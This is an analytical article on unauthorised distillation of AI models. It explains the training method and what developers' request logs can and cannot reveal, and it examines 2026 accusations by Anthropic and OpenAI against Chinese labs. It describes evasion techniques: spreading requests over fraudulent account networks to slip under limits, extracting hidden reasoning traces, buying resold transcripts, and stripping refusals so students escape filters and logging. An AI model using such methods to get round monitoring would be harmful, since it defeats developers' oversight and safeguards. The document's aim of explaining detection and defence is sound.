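# Monitoring distilled models: what the original developer can and cannot see

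## How distillation works and where a developer can observe it

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is also called a derived or distilled model. Companies mainly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of large, expensive models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it a legitimate technique that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models.

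Disputes arise when the trainer and the teacher's developer are different organisations. Major developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, usually in the terms of use, the contract a customer accepts to use a model. Anthropic calls distillation against the developer's wishes "illicit", and the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls it "adversarial". "Unauthorised" is more neutral. Every request to the teacher passes through computers that its developer controls, but the student runs wherever its owner puts it and sends no data back to the teacher's developer.

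### Training on answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Training changes the parameters so that certain continuations become more likely. In distillation the trainer sends prompts to the teacher, keeps the answers, and changes the student until it would be likely to give those answers itself. With x for a prompt, y for the teacher's answer and θ for the student's parameters, the trainer minimises

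L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the saved pairs. The term p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student, given x, would write exactly y. It is the product of the probabilities of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt's own tokens do not count towards the loss, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, specify, so the student practises answering and not asking.

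Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 prime?" and the teacher answers "No, 7 × 13", which we can treat for simplicity as three tokens, "No", "7" and "13". An untrained student might give them probabilities of, to invent some figures, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5. The product is 0.05, so this pair adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes and repeats. After some rounds, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the pair's loss about 0.38. The student learns little more than a fact about 91 from this one pair. Training on many thousands of worked factorisations favours changes that capture something of the method, because the same parameters have to make all the answers likely at once.

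This procedure neither reads nor changes the teacher's weights. The teacher enters the formula only through y, and the trainer adjusts only θ, which the trainer already holds. The idea goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which aimed to shrink machine-translation models. The student was meant to match the teacher's whole distribution over possible sentences, q(y | x), which means minimising −Σ q(y | x) log p_θ(y | x) over every sentence the teacher could produce. That sum has too many terms to compute, but it is the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over answers drawn from the teacher, so the trainer can estimate it from a sample. Kim and Rush mostly used a single high-scoring translation per sentence instead, which worked well. The average is lowest when p_θ equals q, so in principle, with enough answers, a large enough student can match the teacher's behaviour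 on the kinds of prompt in the sample.

A trainer with access to the teacher's internals would get more information from each answer, because the full list of probabilities at every token also shows which alternatives the teacher nearly chose. This is called white-box distillation, and the text-only version is called black-box. Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the text-only version in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts and trained five smaller models on them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then graded the results on a scale where 50 means as good as its own answers. The teacher scored 51.7. Training with the formula above raised a small Llama model from 44.0 to 47.6, but a larger Qwen model only from 50.0 to 50.6, and the Qwen model got slightly worse on two of three sets of prompts from other sources.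 The Qwen model reached 52.1 with a more complex method, in which a second network learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student is trained to make its answers harder to distinguish.

A model gave these grades to chat answers, and they are a poor guide to whether harder skills transfer. They do show that training on text can make a student measurably more like its teacher. Other experiments have used much less text. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes students trained on 4,000 answers each, with no access to the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data.

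All these students were capable language models before distillation began. Chen and colleagues point out that plain imitation trains the student only on good answers, never on its own mistakes, so errors build up in use, when it must continue from its own possibly flawed words. Their remedy pairs each teacher answer with the student's earlier attempt and trains the student to prefer the teacher's. Both this method and that of Ye and colleagues take only text from the teacher, so the teacher's developer could learn little from the requests alone about which method a trainer was using.

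The saved text can include reasoning traces as well as final answers. These traces are the intermediate steps that many current models write out before answering, and developers often hide them from users. One reason to guard the traces, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, is that they can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable as training data.

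### Fine-tuning and weight theft

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. People easily confuse it with distillation, which usually involves fine-tuning as its training step. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, starts from the developer's own model, with all its skills and refusals, and alters it. They need not send the developer any requests, but the developer chose to publish the weights. Someone who distils a model takes only its answers and uses them to train a student, which can differ from the teacher in size and design. A model can be a product of both methods. For example, the Qwen students of Ye and colleagues are fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open weights and distilled versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat.

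Weight theft differs from distillation because a thief who copies the parameter file has the teacher itself and doesn't need to train anything. Developers defend against this by securing their computers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's parameters, among the measures around GPT-6 Astra. Such measures do little against distillation. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) notes that a competitor can pay for access through the API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model), respect the usage limits, hold valid accounts and still extract much of what makes the model valuable, without breaching any server. The weights may qualify as a trade secret, but any customer can get the model's answers. Anthropic alleges that large distillation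 campaigns typically do involve fraud, such as fake accounts and stolen payment cards, but even then the fraud provides access to the answers and not to the weights.

### Five stages from request to use

The path from a request to the teacher to a person using the student has five stages: query, collection, training, release and use.

At the **query** stage, the trainer sends prompts and receives answers. An exchange is one request and its response, and companies count suspected distillation in exchanges. The request log is the developer's record of exchanges, together with account, payment and network data. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps logs that may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the protection of its services requires it. Anthropic by default keeps prompts and answers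 for its most capable models for at least 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms.

The developer can best observe distillation while the distiller is querying its model, but this view has gaps. A single exchange rarely identifies a distiller, since a request for a carefully explained piece of data analysis looks the same whether it comes from an analyst or from someone building a training set. To find the pattern, the developer has to store many exchanges and look across them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies the 30-day retention rule on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Some approved business customers, however, have zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*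 (2026) acknowledges that safety systems compatible with that arrangement have judged each interaction separately, and previews a system meant to look across interactions while keeping the privacy promise. Anthropic's alternative lets customers hold the stored data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems scan it, with warnings going to the customer.

Even a complete log identifies only accounts, and the name on an account may be false. Attributing a set of accounts to an organisation takes further evidence, and the accusations that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 depend heavily on this attribution.

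**Collection** happens on the trainer's side. The trainer stores the answers, discards the bad ones and perhaps mixes the rest with other data. The developer knows which answers it sent but not which ones the trainer kept. It knows even less if the trainer never queried the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that some laboratories buy saved transcripts from resellers. In that case, the developer's log contains other people's requests and no trace of the buyer.

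**Training** happens on hardware that the trainer owns or rents, and the teacher's developer normally sees none of it. An exception is when a customer trains the student on the developer's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI stores data from those jobs until the customer deletes it. Ordinary requests can also contain traces of training. The Frontier Model Forum describes trainers who submit answers or reasoning for the teacher to grade or criticise. If the student wrote that text, the developer receives unlabelled samples of an unfinished model's output.

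At **release**, the student's developer either publishes the weights or offers the model through its own service. The teacher's developer can then download the student or send it prompts, as any journalist or academic can. Unlike them, it may also have its own logs to compare with the student's answers. But a student can appear months after the last query to the teacher, and by then logs kept for 30 days will have expired unless the teacher's developer had already opened an investigation.

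During **use**, prompts go to whichever computer runs the student, which may belong to the student's developer, a hosting company or the user. The teacher's developer sees none of this traffic unless it hosts the student, as when it distils its own model and sells the result. When someone runs an open-weight student on a private machine, even the student's developer sees nothing. The teacher's developer also cannot withdraw access to the student. It can close the accounts that queried the teacher, which stops further exchanges, but the finished student keeps working.

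### Safeguards in the model and around it

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Some are part of the model. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the weights, so any copy of the weights includes it, although further training can weaken it. Other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's systems. Filters check prompts and answers, logs record them, and staff investigate suspicious accounts and ban them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports, for example, that when OpenAI's system flags an action by Astra as possible misuse, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, and a task running through the API stops.

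Training on outputs cannot copy the safeguards around the original model because, as the formula shows, the student changes only in response to pairs of prompts and answers. Filters, logs and account bans are separate from those answers. If a filter blocks a request, the trainer gets an error notice or nothing. A student trained on such notices might learn to write similar ones, but it would still have no program checking its traffic and no customer account that could be closed. The student's owner can build new filters and logs, but someone running downloaded weights at home can leave them out.

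Unlike filters, logging and bans, refusals can transfer through distillation because they are among the teacher's answers. If the trainer's data contain enough refusals, the student will tend to refuse too. Company statements do not always distinguish refusals from other safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum writes that distillation can copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, and in September that its robust safeguards "do not transfer". The September wording is accurate for filters, logging and bans but too strong as a general rule for refusals, since the outcome depends on which prompts the trainer sent and which answers the trainer kept. A trainer who wants coding skill will collect few refusals and can delete those that turn up, though the student may still refuse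 some requests because of its earlier training. OpenAI's later experiments on cyber skills are relevant to what happens in practice. All these organisations sell teacher models or represent companies that do, so they have a commercial reason to describe unauthorised students as dangerous, although the point about filters and logs does not depend on their statements.

The commercial complaint is that a competitor pays for some exchanges and obtains abilities that cost the developer far more to create. The safety concern is who can use those abilities, and under what supervision. If someone asks the teacher for help breaking into a company's network, the model may refuse or a filter may block its answer, and investigators may later use the log to trace the account. If the same person runs an open-weight student on a private machine, only the student's own refusals can stop the attempt, and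 nobody else learns of it. Filtering the teacher's answers more strictly may not prevent this because, as OpenAI notes, a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work may pick up skills that also help an attacker.

Much of this applies to any capable open-weight model, distilled or not. But unauthorised distillation can also put abilities that a developer chose to offer only under supervision into a model that the developer cannot supervise.

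## Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026: what request logs reveal about unauthorised distillation

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish what they had seen at the query stage and to name the companies they held responsible. Almost every figure comes from the accusers' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. News reports such as The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeat Anthropic's numbers and attribute them to the company, so they are not independent confirmation.

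### The published counts

On February 23 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the three companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts.

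In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the technology group behind the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's capabilities. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the accusation in a letter of June 10 to US Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, which mentions almost 25,000 accounts. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 and called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. In September Anthropic published much larger figures and accused more companies. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of days.

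| Published | Company accused | Exchanges (more than) | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | not stated | |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | not stated | |
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | not stated | |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
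| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap from May 1 to June 5, so they should not be added together. If all 28.8 million exchanges in the earlier figure fell within the overlap, the other 122 million in the later figure would have to come from the 56 days between June 6 and July 31, at about 2.2 million a day. Both figures can be right, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but the campaign would have had to run at about three quarters of that rate for eight weeks. Later detection probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic wrote its letter five days after the end of the period it covered, and by September its investigators had had three more months to connect accounts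 to Alibaba, including accounts active in May.

Anthropic may also have changed what it counted. In September it described two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000, but gave no total to compare with the 25,000 in the letter. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a count for Alibaba depends on whether Anthropic assigned whole accounts to a company or sorted requests individually. Anthropic did not explain the difference in its September report.

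The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September is a poor measure of how fast unauthorised distillation grew. Anthropic says it strengthened its detection software during the year, which would have raised the count even if the distillers had changed nothing. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their own customers' requests to Claude, but does not say how many of the exchanges it attributes to them in September were relayed requests.

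### From a harmless request to a named company

In February Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen many times. In it, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks, as an honest analyst might, for insights grounded in real data and supported by "complete and transparent reasoning".

One such request is weak evidence of distillation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 accounts in a million belong to distillers, that half of the distillers' requests look like this one, and that 1 in 100 ordinary requests does too. If every account sends one request, about 50 matching requests come from distillers and about 10,000 from everyone else. If the developer banned every account that sent a matching request, about 199 of every 200 bans would be mistaken.

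Repeated requests make distillation easier to identify, but repetition within a single account helps less than one might expect, because a firm that builds a reporting tool on Claude will send the same template thousands of times. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, an article on a US government advisory, cautions that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as distillation, so volume alone is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* adds that each of the common methods has benign uses, including asking a model to grade or criticise reasoning.

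A prompt is more suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of apparently unconnected accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Even then, hundreds of strangers might have copied it from the same tutorial, so investigators look for links between the accounts that a tutorial would not create. Anthropic alleges that the accounts it connected to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical patterns with coordinated timing. This suggested load balancing, in which a program divides one stream of work among many accounts so that none carries too much.

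Network data can also tie accounts together, even when the names and email addresses are false. Anthropic compares the IP addresses that requests come from and looks for other signs of shared servers. But the accounts' common owner may be a proxy service rather than a distiller. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The Alibaba accounts present the same difficulty because they included traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, so it can justify banning a reseller whoever the customers are, but it needs evidence about who wrote the requests before it can accuse a particular company.

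To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic relies mostly on request metadata, the information that accompanies a request besides the prompt itself. Anthropic says it used the metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. If the matches are sound, this is the most direct evidence in the February disclosure, because it identifies the person using the account and not just the reseller. However, Anthropic has not published the metadata or said which fields matched. An employee may also use Claude privately, against an employer's wishes, though this is a less plausible explanation for 3.4 million exchanges than for a few thousand. Nor does a match for a few accounts establish who ran the rest of the cluster.

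Anthropic adds that in some cases other firms saw the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. This makes it less likely that the finding comes from a mistake in one company's logs. It is weaker evidence of who the actors are, since firms that exchange warnings may also pass on each other's conclusions. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It has a reason to withhold the details, since distillers could use them to hide better, but this means readers can judge its reasoning without being able to check the data.

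### Exchanges per account

Developers can limit each account's hourly or daily use. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well such limits would work against a distiller who spreads requests over many accounts.

The February campaigns involved 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so readers cannot calculate a daily rate to compare with a limit. The number of exchanges per account also varied widely. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, which is more than 3,400 per account even if it used almost a thousand.

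In the September figures for Alibaba, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts. That is at most about 860 exchanges per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Nobody types that many questions into a chat window, but a small company running several coding agents could plausibly send as many requests, because an agent sends a new one after each step of a task. The account count applies to the peak and not to the three-month total of 151 million exchanges, so dividing that total by 3,500 does not give a meaningful average per account.

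If the developer limited each account to 500 exchanges a day, the distiller would need 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep up 3 million exchanges a day. A proxy network with 20,000 accounts could supply the same volume at 150 exchanges per account, so only a limit below 150 would constrain it, and a limit that low would also turn away many legitimate developers. Limits raise the distiller's costs, since every extra account needs an identity and a means of payment, but they do not cap the total number of exchanges.

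Other campaigns spread their requests much more thinly. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests came from 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than 6 per account per day. By contrast, Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, allegedly used 273 accounts to send 770,609 exchanges through one part of its pipeline in ten days, or about 280 per account per day, not counting its other traffic. No single limit would separate these accounts from ordinary ones, so Anthropic and OpenAI both look for networks of accounts.

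### MiniMax, from query to release

Anthropic describes MiniMax's campaign in the most detail. The traffic targeted the use of software tools and agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic traced the campaign to MiniMax through metadata and signs of shared servers, and the timing of the traffic fitted the company's public product roadmap.

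Anthropic says that when it then released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch when a better model appears, so the change is weak evidence of what the answers were for. It is better evidence of central control, because many supposedly separate accounts switched together. MiniMax later launched its own model, and Anthropic says the episode gave it a view of distillation "from data generation through to model launch".

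That description slightly overstates what Anthropic saw. Anthropic saw the queries directly, and the release was public, but Anthropic inferred the collection and training in between from the content of the prompts and the match with the roadmap. The February post does not name the Claude or MiniMax model, give dates for either, or compare the student's answers with those in the log.

Anthropic does not say when it cut off the accounts, so it is also unclear what early detection achieved. A developer that bans such accounts at once loses sight of the operator, who may return under other names. Leaving the accounts open and watching them lets the developer learn more about who the operator is and what they want, but also gives the operator more training data.

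In September Anthropic also alleged that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. From this choice of models, Anthropic infers that the purpose was to save exchanges for training. But a reseller might make the same choice simply because its customers cannot easily get foreign models. If Anthropic is right, signals based on the wording of prompts would fail here, because real customers with real tasks would have written the prompts.

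### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI's most detailed disclosure concerns attempts to obtain hidden reasoning traces, which it calls protected reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The volume was low at first, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a relevant extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompt patterns across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and it says it had fully disrupted the cluster by July 28.

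That is about four requests per user in two days, too few for a volume limit to flag any of the users. OpenAI evidently recognised the requests by their content. The operators were trying to make the model reproduce hidden reasoning in readable form, which is far more distinctive than a request for data analysis. OpenAI stresses that the operators did not break its encryption or get into a database of conversations.

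Press reports differ slightly on how the count of suspicious users reached 15,000. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) says the number climbed to 15,000 by July 28, which suggests that the campaign nearly quadrupled in a few days. In The Tribune's version, further investigation uncovered the larger cluster, and many of its members could have been active earlier. The Tribune's version fits how such investigations usually go, with investigators using a distinctive prompt to find one group of accounts and then following links between accounts to find others. If that version is right, the increase from 4,000 to 15,000 reflects the progress of OpenAI's investigation more than the growth of the campaign.

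These are counts of attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the attempts were "not necessarily successful", and that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models targeted or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. So the operators may have obtained a great deal of reasoning, or very little.

OpenAI's attribution is narrower than most of Anthropic's. It attributes a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, but says it does not know whether all the operators belonged to one actor. It published no technical evidence for this attribution, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding more information for security reasons. Its uncertainty about the rest seems reasonable. Tom's Hardware reports that independent security researchers were testing related weaknesses in the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic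 and Google in early July, and later reported them to the companies. Their requests would have had much the same aim as a distiller's, during the same week as the earliest activity OpenAI found. Nothing suggests that OpenAI confused the two groups, but request logs don't show why someone made a request.

### Bans, replacements and shared warnings

OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts it had found, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed a weakness that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover the contents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* covers OpenAI's November 20 post, which also describes the company's later defences. It reports that OpenAI had detected several unauthorised distillation campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a pace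 that had risen significantly over the summer.

These weekly totals are better evidence of how much enforcement OpenAI does than of how much distillation it stops. An operator who loses an account can open another, which then adds to a later week's total. Anthropic reported that when it banned the first pool of accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to the second. In a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic banned the accounts of a reseller serving biologists and worked with partners to take down the relay network, but the operator regained access within days.

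Both companies try to act against a whole network at once. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI acts against the entire network once it has confirmed a violation. The drawback of waiting is that the accounts keep working during the investigation.

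Stricter checks at sign-up are an alternative, though every honest customer has to pass them too. In February Anthropic tightened verification for accounts held by educational users, security researchers and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most. It can also require a user to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to a US Senate committee in April, said that American companies had had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

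A distiller can also split its work between different developers' models, so that no developer sees all of it. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up when that model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then allegedly got the answers from another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade them. The other company's log would contain many security problems and Anthropic's many requests to grade answers, and either might pass for ordinary security research or testing.

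Companies now exchange some of this information. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators, such as the network details of suspicious accounts, with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on the subject is dated the same day. OpenAI passed its July findings to the Forum and to government channels, and worked with outside providers to shut down accounts that reached its models through their services. It also says it regularly shares indicators with other developers. The practice is older than these announcements. Just Security recounts that Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

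Shared indicators help most when a distiller uses the same servers, payment cards or resellers at several companies, and less once the distiller has replaced them. The companies that share warnings also compete with the companies they accuse, so outsiders have good reason to want the conclusions checked independently.

### From exchanges to a trained student

Even with a perfect count of a distiller's requests, a developer would not know how many of the answers went into training. Anthropic's totals include several kinds of work. It says that DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and partly to rewrite politically sensitive answers to satisfy Chinese censorship. Most of the 3 million exchanges that it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected.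 Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the customer requests it relayed.

Exchanges also differ greatly in size. One may be a single grade and another a long programming session, but each counts as one. The ranking could change if one counted words or usable training examples instead, even though MiniMax had 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek had 150,000.

Anthropic sometimes claims to know what happened during training. It states that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Ordinary distillation queries could not show this, but several of the accused companies also used Claude as a programming assistant, and those requests might. According to the September report, Alibaba used Claude to build internal systems for model development, and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had Claude write the software for its distillation and monitor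 the training runs. When an engineer pastes training code into Claude, Anthropic's logs contain a record of the training stage. Such a record depends on the trainer being careless or indifferent, and Anthropic does not say whether it based its claim about Qwen on one.

How much the students gained is even less certain. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the trainer obtains and how much computing power is available for training. The student model matters too, as the uneven gains in Ye and colleagues' experiments showed. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. That finding makes large gains for the accused companies plausible, but it does not show how much they gained, because their models also learned from other data and by other methods.

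Anthropic went further in February, when it wrote that rapid advances at the accused laboratories "depend in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic cannot establish this from its log, because it would need to know how good the same models would have been without Claude's answers, and only their developers could run that comparison. Anthropic also openly supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and the claim helped the case for that policy by offering an explanation for Chinese progress other than the failure of the restrictions.

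### What the accused companies have said

There have been few direct replies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have responded publicly to the February figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before the September disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, and it covers only how Kimi K3 was made, not whether people working for Moonshot sent the requests.

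Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, who defended the companies and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian said that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Chen and Zhang also note that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used for training without permission. In April a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had rejected similar accusations from the White House as groundless.

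The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but it does not affect whether the logs are accurate. The point about common practice is more relevant, and people outside China make it too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the open Olmo models at the American research institute Ai2, describes training on the outputs of closed commercial models as an industry standard and a long-standing grey area. Olmo itself learned partly from closed models. If the practice is that common, many other customers' requests would also look like distillation to a developer that searched for them, and the published cases reflect a choice about whom to investigate and name as well as what the logs contain. No industry custom excuses the alleged use of fake identities and stolen payment cards. These are also the allegations that a payment company or a cloud provider could check against its own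 records.

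## Purchased transcripts and public datasets: training on outputs obtained second-hand

Most of the companies accused in 2026 allegedly queried the teacher themselves under false names. A trainer can also use answers that other people requested. Someone with an ordinary account asks the teacher a question for their own reasons, a company or website keeps the answer, and the trainer later uses it to train a student. The trainer therefore never appears in the developer's request log.

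### The trade in transcripts

In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had trained on transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors. According to Anthropic, the users had reached Claude through intermediaries, such as third-party applications and routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. A routing service holds accounts with several developers and passes each customer's request to one of their models. It must handle the full text of the request and the answer, so it can keep copies without the developer or the customer noticing.

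Such traffic looks like normal use because it comes from ordinary users. The large account networks stood out because a distiller who generates data in bulk tends to repeat prompts and coordinate accounts. A programmer who fixes a bug through a routing service does neither, and the request looks the same whether or not the service sells the transcript a month later. The vendor can also sell one transcript to several laboratories, but the developer's log still shows a single exchange.

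Anthropic did not publish an exchange count for SenseTime, name the vendors, say how many transcripts SenseTime bought, or identify the model they helped to train. It also did not explain how it learned of the purchases. The most likely source is SenseTime's own use of Claude, since Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, and code that loads a purchased dataset can easily reveal where the data came from. If so, Anthropic learned of the purchases only because SenseTime also used Claude.

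SenseTime does not appear to have responded publicly. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. The ministry was responding to American officials, not to the claim about SenseTime.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts, and describes this as harder to stop than direct querying. The article draws on Anthropic's September report and Bloomberg's reporting, so it may not be independent evidence of the trade. It gives no prices or volumes.

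A developer can still control what text the intermediary receives. Anthropic says Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. This affects even buyers Anthropic cannot identify, because an intermediary cannot sell reasoning it never received. But it also gives honest customers less to inspect, and it leaves the final answers and code as useful as before. Anthropic can also ban an intermediary it catches, though its terms of use may not bind a buyer who never accepted them.

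### The Reuters review

Trainers who don't appear in a developer's logs sometimes describe their work publicly. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread in China from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. The documents describe researchers who use American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, companies that build software to automate the process, and specialist workers who prepare the results for training.

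Besides a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the article describes two papers in some detail. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers reported using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training examples in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the examples, then used them to train small Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. None of the three institutions answered Reuters' requests for comment.

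A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is reuse. The American model answers a difficult, expensive query once, and the Chinese team can then train on the answer as often as it likes.

This evidence has different weaknesses from Anthropic's. Anyone can check a published paper, and researchers have little reason to name a teacher model they didn't use. But public documents over-represent people who saw no need to hide their methods, and a company that knowingly broke a developer's terms would probably not describe it in a patent. Reuters does not say how many of the 300 documents mention American models, so the review cannot show how common the practice is. A research paper by Alibaba staff also does not show that the same data went into the company's commercial models. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, and Reuters notes that it is legal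 and widespread elsewhere.

### How 5,000 answers became a training set

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the Shanghai Jiao Tong study, shows that a small collection of outputs can be useful. The researchers wanted to reproduce the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length and try again after finding mistakes. OpenAI hid that reasoning, so the researchers prompted the model to write out comparable reasoning in its answers. They report collecting tens of thousands of samples, all on mathematical problems.

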